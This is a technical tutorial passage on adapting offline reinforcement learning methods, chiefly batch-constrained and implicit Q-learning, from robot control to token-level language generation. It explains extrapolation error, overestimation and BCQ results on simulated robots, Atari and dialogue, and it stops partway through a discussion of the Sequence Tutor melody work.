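# Adapting batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning from offline control to language generation

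## Offline Q-learning and text generation as a sequence of token choices

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything new. It used to be called batch reinforcement learning, which is why some methods have "batch" in their names. Most of the field developed using simulated robots. Batch-constrained Q-learning (2018) and implicit Q-learning (2021) both address the tendency of a program that learns only from a record to overrate actions that rarely appear in it. From 2019 on, researchers applied these ideas to chatbots and other language models, where each decision is the choice of the next word.

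### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a decision problem as a loop. At each step the learner (the field calls it the agent) is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward $r$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

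$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The aim is a policy whose return is as high as possible on average.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V(s)$ is the average return from $s$ when the policy chooses the first action too, so it equals the mean of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Suppose half of a shop's clerks open their reply to a complaint by asking for the order number, and the other half open with a long apology. If the question leads to a solved case 80% of the time and the apology 40%, and a solved case earns a reward of 1, then without discounting the Q-values are 0.8 and 0.4, the state value is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2.

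Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy. It works from single recorded steps. Given a state, an action, the reward and the next state, it computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards it. When a neural network holds the estimates, training reduces the squared difference $(y - Q(s,a))^2$, usually with a slowly changing copy of the network supplying the Q-values inside the target. The maximum is there because the best that anyone can do after this step is to take the best action in the next state. An update of this kind, reward plus the estimated value of what follows, is a Bellman backup. Each backup carries information about a reward one step further back in time, so a reward at the end of a long sequence reaches the opening moves only after many of them.

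The Q-learning update does not depend on who chose the action $a$, so a program can apply it to steps that other people or programs took. This makes Q-learning a natural candidate for learning from a log.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the usual online setting, the agent acts, sees the result and corrects its estimates. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem by removing that loop. The algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded steps and must produce the best policy it can before anyone uses that policy. They distinguish this from "off-policy" learning, a broader term for any method that can use data from another policy. Many off-policy methods still collect new data during training, and some of them fail without it.

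The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever produced the dataset, whether one program or a mixture of hundreds of clerks with different habits. Its support in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability, $\pi_\beta(a|s) > 0$. A finite log can easily miss an action in the support if clerks rarely take it. The maximum in the Q-learning target ranges over all actions, whether or not they are in the support, including those for which the log has no result to check the estimate against. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) note in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the resulting errors can then spread through the backups.

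Offline learning has a second limitation that no algorithm removes. If the log contains no examples of high-reward situations, the learner may have no way to discover them, because exploration ends before learning starts.

Training a dialogue system offline avoids practising on people. Levine and colleagues give the example of a chatbot on a shopping site that tries to bring a visitor to a purchase. Training it by trial and error would take a prohibitive number of live visitors, whereas a shop with human staff can record their conversations with customers. A simulated customer could replace the live visitors, but Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, doubt that anyone can build a realistic simulator of human replies for sufficiently rich dialogue. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy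 Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, argue that offline training is also safer, because developers can test the policy before it talks to anyone, while a system that learns live may pick up inappropriate behaviour in public. Developers can also reuse old conversations when their goal changes, for example by rescoring the same log to reward cheerful chats instead of long ones.

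### Text as a chain of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. This can be treated as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, from both speakers, and the action is the next token. Snell and colleagues include a special end-of-turn token among the actions, so ending a turn is also an action.

Take a very short customer-service exchange. A customer writes that a parcel is late. The clerk asks "Which order?", the customer answers "Number 4417", the clerk writes "Refund sent." and the customer says thanks. The shop's log marks the case as solved, which counts as a reward of 1. Some of the clerk's steps look like this:

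| State (text so far) | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint | "Which" | 0 | The same text plus "Which", with certainty |
| The complaint, then "Which" | "order" | 0 | The same text plus "order", with certainty |
| The complaint, then "Which order?" | End of turn | 0 | A reply from the customer, here the order number |
| Everything up to the order number | "Refund" | 0 | The same text plus "Refund", with certainty |
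| Everything up to "Refund sent." | End of turn | 1 | Thanks from the customer, and the end |

Transitions within the clerk's turn are deterministic, because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. Chance enters at the end of the turn, when the customer might send the number, say they have lost it, or start shouting. The customer's words become part of the next state, but they are never actions, so the learner needs no Q-values for them. Jaques and colleagues build this into the backup. In the middle of an utterance, the target uses the Q-values for the bot's next token. At the last token of the utterance, they first append the human's reply and then use the Q-values for the first token of the bot's following turn. Over a large log, the value of ending the turn after "Which order?" therefore averages over the different replies customers give.

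Rewards are sparse in all the tasks that Snell and colleagues studied, since only an end-of-turn token can earn a non-zero reward. If every word and punctuation mark above counts as one token, the clerk makes eight choices and the reward comes on the eighth. With the discount of 0.99 per token that they used in their experiments, the return from the first choice is $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. The discount has little effect here, but over a 200-token reply it would shrink the reward to about 0.135 at the first token, so even a discount that looks mild can favour shorter replies.

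Strictly speaking, the state includes more than the text so far. A customer's mood and intentions affect the reply, but the transcript contains only traces of them. Snell and colleagues therefore call the problem partially observable and treat the token history as an observation that stands in for the hidden state. Jaques and colleagues call the conversation so far the state, and this looser usage is harmless for most purposes.

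Some dialogue systems instead treat a whole utterance as a single action. With the 20,000-word vocabulary that Jaques and colleagues used, there are about $10^{43}$ strings of ten words. No program can score them all, so a method that works at this level samples some complete replies and ranks those. Token-level actions turn the search into a series of small choices, but values must then be backed up through many more steps.

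### What changes between a robot and a sentence

Batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning were first developed for continuous control. A simulated walking robot, for example, has a state made of positions and speeds, and its action is a short list of real numbers that set the torques at its joints. These actions form a continuum, so nobody can compute the maximum in the Q-learning target by checking every one. The common solution is to train a second network, the actor, to output actions with high estimated value. Finding the maximum over tokens doesn't require an actor, because one pass of a network can output a Q-value for every entry in the vocabulary, and the largest can be picked directly. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat this as a substantial difference between the two settings, because the improved policy can be computed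 exactly from the Q-values when actions are discrete but has to be trained when they are continuous.

However, an exact maximum over 20,000 noisy estimates tends to select one that is far too high, and Jaques and colleagues expected the size of the vocabulary to make this overestimation worse. Tokens also lack the smooth ordering of torques. A torque slightly above a recorded one usually has a similar effect, so a value learned for one torque helps estimate the values of nearby torques. Words that are close together in a dictionary, such as "refund" and "refuse", can have very different effects on a customer.

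The larger difference, which makes the transfer attractive, is that text already has a general-purpose model of which actions are likely. For a robot, no such model of sensible torques is readily available, so a method that keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour has to fit one to the dataset. A pretrained language model has learned from a great deal of writing to give the probability of each possible next token, so it is formally a policy, $p(a|s)$. Jaques and colleagues argue that such a model is more robust than one fitted to a small set of logged conversations, and they also start their Q-network from its weights.

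A general language model reflects how people write in general, but a particular shop's clerks may write quite differently. A prior is a pretrained model used as a reference for plausible text. A behaviour model is a language model trained further on the logged conversations to approximate $\pi_\beta$.

### One improvement or many

The simplest way to use a log is to estimate the value of what the behaviour policy already does and then improve on it once. For the estimate, one replaces the maximum in the target with the action $a'$ that actually came next in the data:

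$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Single-step RL approximates the Q-values of the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, forms a new policy that favours the actions with the highest values, and then stops learning. It still involves many Bellman backups, but each assumes that $\pi_\beta$ will handle the rest of the conversation. Q-learning assumes at each backup that the best available choices will follow, so improvements at late steps raise the values of earlier ones. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), single-step RL uses the Bellman expectation equation, while implicit Q-learning uses the Bellman optimality equation.

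Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. Favourable sentences tend to begin "The movie was" and unfavourable ones "The movie wasn't", but the most favourable of all also begin "The movie wasn't". In an example with invented numbers, "was" always leads to mild praise worth 0.6, while "wasn't" leads to a complaint worth 0 in nine cases out of ten and to a rave worth 1 in the tenth. Single-step RL gives "wasn't" a value of 0.1 and picks "was". With repeated backups, the value of "wasn't" comes from its best continuation and rises to 1 (again ignoring the discount), so the policy picks "wasn't" and continues to the rave. Snell and colleagues later used the word game Wordle to build a test with this structure.

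Repeated backups can also join good parts of different trajectories, or complete runs from start to finish, which researchers call stitching. Suppose two clerks both begin by asking for the order number. The first deals well with customers who have it but badly with those who have lost it, and the second does the opposite. A learner that backs up the best choice from each branch can combine the two clerks' strengths, and it will value the shared opening based on the combined behavior.

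Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, demonstrated the gap in a small U-shaped maze. Their dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 of random moves, with a reward of 10 at the goal. The single-step values faded much too quickly with distance from the goal, as expected when the behaviour policy moves mostly at random, and the resulting policy was poor. Implicit Q-learning, which uses repeated backups, came close to the true optimal values. The same pattern appeared in four medium and large mazes for a simulated ant robot from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Few or no recorded runs in these mazes were near-optimal, and the single-step method never scored above 0.3 on a normalised scale, while implicit Q-learning scored between 39.6 and 71.2. On nine walking and running datasets the totals were nearly equal, at 684.6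 for the single-step method and 692.4 for implicit Q-learning.

Stitching is harder in text than in a maze. Two paths through a maze can cross, and from the crossing onwards they share a state. If the state is the entire conversation, two conversations that differ in a single early word never share a state again. Exact stitching is then possible only along a shared opening, and anything beyond that depends on the network generalizing across similar histories.

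Repeated policy improvement also doesn't always beat a single step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared single-step and repeated versions of one algorithm on D4RL's locomotion tasks, and the single step often scored higher. On data from a medium-quality policy for a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 83.3, against 53.0 when they repeated the cycle of evaluation and improvement. They attribute the difference to estimation errors, which each new round of optimisation exploits and amplifies. Repeated improvement did better on data from random behaviour, though all the scores were low. For a simulated running robot, it scored 13.7, against 6.9 for the single step. They recommend repeated improvement when the dataset is large and covers many different actions, and a single step when the behaviour policy is already fairly good and its coverage is narrow.

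Customer-service logs partly fit both descriptions. The reward arrives late, as in the mazes, and different clerks have strengths worth combining. But clerks are mostly competent, and at any point in a sentence they use only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. This narrow coverage favours stopping after one step.

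## Extrapolation error and batch-constrained Q-learning

Narrow coverage causes trouble when the maximum in the Q-learning target falls on an action that no clerk ever took in that state. The Q-network still outputs a value for that action. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called the resulting mistake extrapolation error and traced it to a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the learned policy would visit. Their remedy, first circulated in 2018, is batch-constrained Q-learning.

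### Where the error comes from

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to three related causes, which they call absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

The simplest cause of extrapolation error is absent data. Suppose no clerk in the log answered a complaint about a late parcel with "Congratulations". The network's value estimate for that word then depends on what it has learned about other words in other states, and can be arbitrarily wrong if the log contains nothing similar.

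Model bias affects recorded actions as well. The correct target averages over all possible outcomes of an action, but a log contains only a sample of them. If ten clerks asked for the order number and nine of the customers had it, Q-learning treats nine in ten as the true rate. When outcomes are random, removing this error completely may require an infinitely large log.

Training mismatch can persist even when the log covers an action. The network minimises the average error over the recorded steps, so an action that makes up 3 steps in 10,000 gets only 0.03% of the weight, and even a large error in its value barely raises the average. If the learned policy then chooses that action all the time, it relies on an estimate that training did little to correct. Reweighting the steps to match the new policy's behaviour is an obvious fix, but it doesn't help with actions that are missing from the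 log.

### Why the maximum turns noise into overestimation

The maximum of several value estimates tends to be too high, even when the errors in the individual estimates average to zero. Suppose two replies are both truly worth 0.6, and each estimate is independently off by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.7 in three cases out of four and 0.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.65. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this systematic overestimation as a prime source of failure when Q-learning relies on neural networks and similar approximators.

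The excess grows with the number of actions. Suppose that all $n$ actions in a state are equally good, and that the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The maximum then exceeds the true value, on average, by the expected largest of $n$ such draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate this quantity as

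$$(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$$

With 18 actions, the full set of joystick and button combinations on an Atari console, the excess is about 1.8 standard deviations. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it is about 4.0. Having roughly a thousand times as many actions only slightly more than doubles the excess, but the difference matters on the scale of the shop's rewards. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 around a true value of 0.6, the maximum averages 0.78 over 18 actions and 1.0 over 20,000. A value of 1.0 would mean that every complaint is certain to be solved.

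Independence is a strong assumption because one network produces all 20,000 estimates from shared weights, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. An error common to all actions doesn't change the gap between the maximum and the average. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it. Unequal true values also reduce the excess, because a bad action needs a large error to have the highest estimate. However, errors on unfamiliar actions may well be larger than errors on other actions, and the actions with the largest errors are the most likely to have the highest estimate.

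Bellman backups then spread the excess to earlier actions. The inflated maximum at $s'$ becomes part of the target for the recorded action at $s$, so even an action that appears often in the data ends up with too high a value. In the late-parcel exchange, seven further choices follow the clerk's first token. If each added an excess of 0.4, the value of the first token would be about 2.7 too high after discounting, in a task where no return can exceed 1. This error doesn't show up in the training loss, because the estimates can fit inflated targets perfectly.

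An agent that learns online can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, getting a worse result than predicted and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can be useful online, since it leads the agent to explore actions it has little data on. Offline, the agent never tries the action, so no new result enters the dataset and the error remains.

### The Hopper experiments

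Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained an agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains a Q-network together with an actor. Other DDPG agents had collected the data in three ways.

The "final buffer" dataset contains every step from an agent trained online for a million steps with heavy Gaussian noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions. It was intended to cover a wide range of states and actions, and a new agent then learned from all of it. In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents trained side by side for a million steps. One acted in the simulator with milder noise (scale 0.1), and both learned from the same growing record. The "imitation" dataset contains a million steps of expert behaviour, with the best five of 15 trained agents serving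 as the experts.

In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected its data. This happened even with the wide coverage of the final buffer, where the value estimates were highly unstable. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began to take actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Good demonstrations do little to prevent this because they contain few bad actions whose results could lower the value estimates for such actions.

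The most surprising result came from the concurrent experiment, in which two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data. They differed only in that one of them acted in the environment and could therefore test its own mistaken value estimates. A large performance gap opened between them in every trial, and the acting agent's value estimates stayed stable while the other agent's diverged.

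Offline learning can succeed without a correction for extrapolation error. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of the problems, in which random behaviour covers most of the relevant states and actions.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) replicated the concurrent result on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning that uses neural networks. After 100 million steps, the acting and passive agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some of its values.

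However, their follow-up experiments pointed to a different cause. In one, they trained the passive agent on the acting agent's targets, so that both networks learned from identical targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. In another, they froze a trained agent, let it generate data, and continued training an exact copy of it on that data. The copy rapidly got worse, even though it started from a near-optimal policy. The same collapse occurred when the copy only estimated the value of the frozen policy, with no maximum in its targets. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that backups amplify the problem, but that the cause is how a network generalises from data that barely cover the alternatives. Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with its own experience substantially narrowed the gap between the two agents, and replacing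 half closed it.

Single-step RL is also at risk. Its targets don't take a maximum over actions, but it must still favour the actions with the highest estimates at the end, and one inflated estimate for an unfamiliar action can be enough to spoil the policy.

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a toy example that has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Only taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ earns a reward, of 1. The dataset contains the best behaviour, which is to take $a_1$ in $s_0$, arrive in $s_1$, and take $a_0$ to return. They use an older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates an action's value from recorded uses of that action in similar states. With only one example of each action, that example determines the action's value in both states. At a discount of 0.99, the estimates are about 50.25 for $a_1$ and 49.75 for $a_0$, which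 are correct for the two recorded state-action pairs. But the method also applies them to the unrecorded pairs, so the policy picks $a_1$ in $s_1$ too, where it earns nothing.

### The decision process implied by a batch

Fujimoto and colleagues prove their theoretical results for small problems, where a table holds a separate estimate for each state-action pair. They can calculate the error exactly because the estimate for one pair doesn't generalise to another.

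The formal name for the loop of states, actions, rewards and transitions is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Let $M$ be the real one. A batch $\mathcal{B}$ of recorded steps implies a second one, $M_\mathcal{B}$, which has the same states and actions but takes its transition probabilities from the counts in the batch:

$$p_\mathcal{B}(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') \,/\, N(s,a)$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the batch contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times it led to $s'$. If a pair $(s,a)$ never appears in the batch, then taking $a$ in $s$ ends the episode in $M_\mathcal{B}$ with a reward equal to the pair's initial Q-value, because Q-learning never updates that value. Q-learning on the batch converges to the optimal values of $M_\mathcal{B}$ rather than those of the real environment.

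For a policy $\pi$, the extrapolation error of a pair is the true value minus the batch value, $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_\mathcal{B}(s,a)$, so an overestimate makes it negative. It obeys an equation much like a Bellman backup:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p_M(s'|s,a) - p_\mathcal{B}(s'|s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma V^\pi_\mathcal{B}(s')\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a)\, \bar{\epsilon}(s')$$

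Here $r$ is the reward for the step that ends in $s'$, $V^\pi_\mathcal{B}(s')$ is the policy's value of $s'$ in $M_\mathcal{B}$, and $\bar{\epsilon}(s')$ is the average error at $s'$ over the actions that the policy picks there. The first sum is the error that arises at this step. It adds up the differences between the batch frequencies and the true probabilities, each weighted by the reward and the value of $s'$. The second sum is the error from later steps.

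Suppose that a clerk asks "Which order?" and 70% of customers can answer, in which case the clerk solves the case with probability 0.8. The other 30% lose their temper, and the probability is only 0.1. Without discounting, the true value of asking is 0.59. If nine of the ten customers in the log could answer, the batch value is 0.73. The first sum is then $(0.7-0.9) \times 0.8 + (0.3-0.1) \times 0.1 = -0.14$, which is the whole error if the values after each reply are correct.

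For the error to be zero whatever the rewards are, the batch frequencies must equal the true probabilities at every state-action pair that the policy can visit. In a deterministic MDP, each action has only one possible result, so a single example gives the transition exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if every pair that it can visit appears in the batch. Their central theorem is that, in a deterministic MDP, a policy's extrapolation error is zero for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Requiring zero error for all reward functions excludes cases where the initial value for a missing pair happens to be correct.

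Such a policy might not exist. A policy can follow recorded actions into a state for which the batch has no recorded action, leaving it no permitted action. The theorem's second part therefore requires the batch to be coherent, meaning that any state a recorded step leads to must also appear in the batch, unless the episode ends there. If the batch is coherent and contains the starting state, a batch-constrained policy must exist. A log of complete conversations is coherent, but a random sample of single steps or a log that cuts conversations off in the middle generally isn't.

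Batch-constrained Q-learning needs only a small change to the ordinary algorithm. The maximum now ranges over recorded actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With unlimited data from everywhere, the restriction excludes nothing and the algorithm finds the optimal values, as ordinary Q-learning does. With a limited batch, provided that it is coherent and the MDP is deterministic, the algorithm converges to the best of all batch-constrained policies. It doesn't need data on every action in every state.

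Fujimoto and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the learned policy matches or beats the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The guarantee holds if the batch contains everything that the behaviour policy does. It can fail if the behaviour policy is random and the batch is small. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin to choose between a reply that always works and one that never does, and the log contains only one conversation, in which the clerk gave the bad reply. Even the best batch-constrained policy will then always give the bad reply, while the clerk succeeds half the time.

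### Random outcomes and rarely seen states

Text generation is a deterministic MDP only within a clerk's turn, because the customer's reply is random. The guarantee does not hold once the customer replies. One recorded example no longer shows what an action usually leads to, and matching the true probabilities may require infinitely many examples.

Restricting the maximum to recorded actions doesn't stop it from selecting values that are high by chance. Suppose a clerk opened with a joke once, and the case ended well. The joke then has a value of 1 in the batch, while asking for the order number has a value of 0.8, based on hundreds of conversations. Batch-constrained Q-learning chooses the joke because it is in the batch and has the higher value, even though that value comes from one lucky conversation.

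A stricter rule would exclude actions that are rare in their state, and the neural-network versions of the method work roughly this way. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that this rule accounts for the probability of the action given the state but ignores how often the state itself occurs. If a state occurs only once in the data, the one action recorded there has an observed frequency of 100% and passes any threshold, although the evidence for its value is a single event.

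They built two small MDPs, with episodes of two and ten steps, to show the consequences. In one, a chain of choices resembling a combination lock, batch-constrained Q-learning often failed to find the best policy because it backed up values from rarely visited states. In the other, the success rates of earlier methods fell as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in the data. There were too few of them to estimate their values reliably, but enough for the maximum to select those estimates. Success rates recovered only once the dataset was very large.

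Liu and colleagues instead apply the cut-off to the combined frequency of the state and the action. During backups, their algorithm gives any pair below the cut-off a value of 0, the lowest possible in their setting. They prove that, under assumptions about how well the estimates fit, the resulting policy is close to the best policy that stays within well-covered states and actions, even when transitions are random. However, the algorithm must estimate how common each state is. When states are images or whole conversations, this is much harder to learn than which actions are common in a given state.

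### BCQ with neural networks

Continuous actions, such as a robot's torques, almost never repeat exactly, so the algorithm can only require that an action resemble one in the batch. The deep version of the algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), does this with a generative model $G$, which learns to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues used a conditional variational auto-encoder. Its encoder compresses a recorded action and its state into a short random code, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the decoder can take a state and a random code and produce a new action that resembles the recorded ones.

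One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$ and train $G$ to reproduce their actions.
2. For each next state $s'$, sample ten candidate actions from $G$.
3. Shift each candidate by a small amount, at most $\Phi$ in either direction. A separate perturbation network chooses the shift.
4. Score every candidate with two Q-networks, combine the two scores, and use the best combined score in the target.
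5. Move both Q-networks towards the target, and train the perturbation network to choose shifts that raise the first Q-network's score.

Slowly changing copies of the networks supply the shifts and scores inside the target. With $a_i$ for the shifted candidates and $j$ for the two Q-networks, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i} \Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda) \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big]$$

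with $\lambda = 0.75$, which puts three quarters of the weight on the lower score. Where data is plentiful, two separately initialised networks should roughly agree, and where it is scarce they can differ widely, so leaning towards the minimum penalises uncertainty. Suppose one candidate scores 5 and 9 and another scores 6.5 and 6.9. The first has the higher average, but its combined score is 6.0, against 6.6 for the second, so the second sets the target. This also makes actions that lead to unfamiliar states less attractive, which partly addresses rare states, though without a count of how often each state occurs.

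The perturbation network lets the learner find a slightly better torque without sampling from $G$ a great many times. It is a small actor that can shift each sampled action by at most $\Phi$. The finished policy follows the same procedure when it runs. It samples ten actions, shifts them, and takes the one that has the highest value under the first Q-network.

The number of candidates and the size of $\Phi$ determine how far BCQ departs from the data. With one candidate and no shift, it imitates the recorded behaviour, and with unlimited candidates and shifts large enough to reach any action, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Ten candidates still leave an overestimation of about 1.5 standard deviations under the independence assumption used above, but the network is now scoring actions similar to those in the data.

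### Results on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three Hopper tasks and on the same tasks for two other MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They also added a harder dataset of imperfect demonstrations, with 100,000 steps from an expert that chose a random action 30% of the time and had noise of scale 0.3 added to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, with a deep Q-network (DQN) that divided each dimension of the action into ten bins, and with two forms of behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions. One form used BCQ's generative model without the Q-networks.

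BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. It also beat all its rivals except on the pure expert data, where plain cloning did best, as expected when the data leave no room for improvement. The imperfect demonstrations are the most informative case, because cloning reproduces the expert's noise along with its skill. Cloning and ordinary Q-learning methods both did poorly there, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert. BCQ's value estimates stayed stable throughout, with one set of hyperparameters for all experiments.

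Two further experiments on the expert data support the idea that BCQ's performance comes from the constraint itself. In the first, loosening the constraint by increasing $\Phi$ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. The second replaced the generative model with groups of four or ten Q-networks and a policy that chose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. This kept the values stable but did not keep the policy near the expert's actions, and it performed worse than BCQ. Disagreement between networks seems too weak a signal to replace a model of the data, at least with groups of this size.

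With slightly different hyperparameters, BCQ sometimes became unstable on one of these tasks, concurrent HalfCheetah, after 750,000 or more training steps. The authors suspect that the generative model had produced actions outside the data. If so, how well BCQ constrains actions depends on how closely its generative model fits the data.

### A threshold for discrete actions

Discrete actions make most of this machinery unnecessary. A network can output the probability of every action, so there is no need to sample candidates, and no need to shift them either. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reduced BCQ to a filter. They trained $G$ by ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action, and allowed an action only if

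$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat{a}} G(\hat{a}|s)} > \tau$$

They set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.3, so an action passes the filter if it is more than 30% as likely as the most likely action. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the $\tau$ of implicit Q-learning, which replaces the filter with an expectile.) If the model gives five actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.16, 0.1 and 0.04, the cut-off is 0.15 and the first three pass. If the most likely action has a probability of only 0.05, the cut-off falls to 0.015, so with a large vocabulary the number of permitted words can vary widely from one position to the next. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and as the threshold approaches 1, the policy imitates the most common action.

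The filter applies both when computing the target and when the policy chooses an action. Given what Ostrovski and colleagues found, the second use matters because extrapolation error could still affect the policy's choice even if the targets were free of it.

Instead of the weighted minimum, the discrete version uses the Double DQN target, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). The current network selects the best permitted action and a slowly changing copy supplies its value, so the target is inflated only when both networks overestimate that action. One network is still a delayed copy of the other, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) note in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the two estimates remain correlated and overestimation persists. They trained two separate Q-functions instead, which reduced overestimation further and scored better than Double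 DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. Decoupling the estimates cannot supply missing data, however, and the passive agents that failed in the Atari replication were already using Double DQN.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the discrete version on nine Atari games. For each game, they trained a DQN online for 10 million steps, then used the partially trained network to record another 10 million. It made a random move one time in five in 80% of the episodes and almost no random moves in the rest. All the offline methods learned from this data. DQN and two more elaborate variants did poorly. The best of the three, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, generally scored below the noisy policy that had produced the data.

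BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the half-trained player that supplied the data, with that player's random moves switched off. The paper calls this closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning. BCQ had learned to leave out the player's mistakes, which is useful, but had rarely found a better way to play. With data from a single player and little exploration, there may have been few better moves to find within the constraint.

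Ordinary DQN's poor performance also depends on the data. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had reported earlier in 2019 that standard methods could learn offline about as well as online when the dataset was the complete 50-million-step history of an agent in training. Such a history includes data from many successive policies, from weak to skilled, so it covers many more alternatives than data from one fixed policy. Consistent with this, Ostrovski and colleagues later found that a larger store of past experience delayed their passive agents' decline but mostly did not prevent it.

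The Atari comparison also included KL-control, which Jaques and colleagues had developed for dialogue a few months before. It often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged downwards, although it did well on Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues allow that more tuning might have helped. Jaques and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on conversations, where KL-control beat DBCQ, their own adaptation of BCQ to words. DBCQ has no threshold and samples its candidate words from a language model. A word with a probability of 1% has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing among ten samples, so over many updates it will regularly be among the candidates for the maximum. A threshold of 0.3 would always exclude that word unless the most likely word had a probability below about 3.3%.

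## Batch constraints and KL-control in dialogue agents

The pretrained language model that supplied DBCQ's candidate words also served as the prior in KL-control. Jaques and colleagues compared the two methods in 2019 on open-ended chat with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with about three times as much data. Their version of KL-control came from earlier work on music.

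### Correcting a melody generator

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated were dull, and 63.3% of their notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note excessively. The researchers turned rules from a composition textbook into rewards, such as −100 for each excessive repetition. These rules cover only part of what makes a melody pleasant, so a network that maximised only these rewards could lose what it had learned from real songs.

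They therefore kept a frozen copy of the trained network as a prior. In the simplest version of the method, the reward for each note also includes the logarithm of the probability that the prior gives it:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a)/c + \log p(a|s)$$

The constant $c$ sets the balance. A larger $c$ gives the rules less weight.

Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes that belonged to a musical motif rose from 5.9% to about 75% in the two best versions. A network trained on the rules without the prior produced notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original model. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 38, which is what each note would have if the original model gave all 38 available actions equal probability. The three versions with a prior stayed closer to the songs, and listeners rated their melodies above those of the original network in paired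 comparisons.

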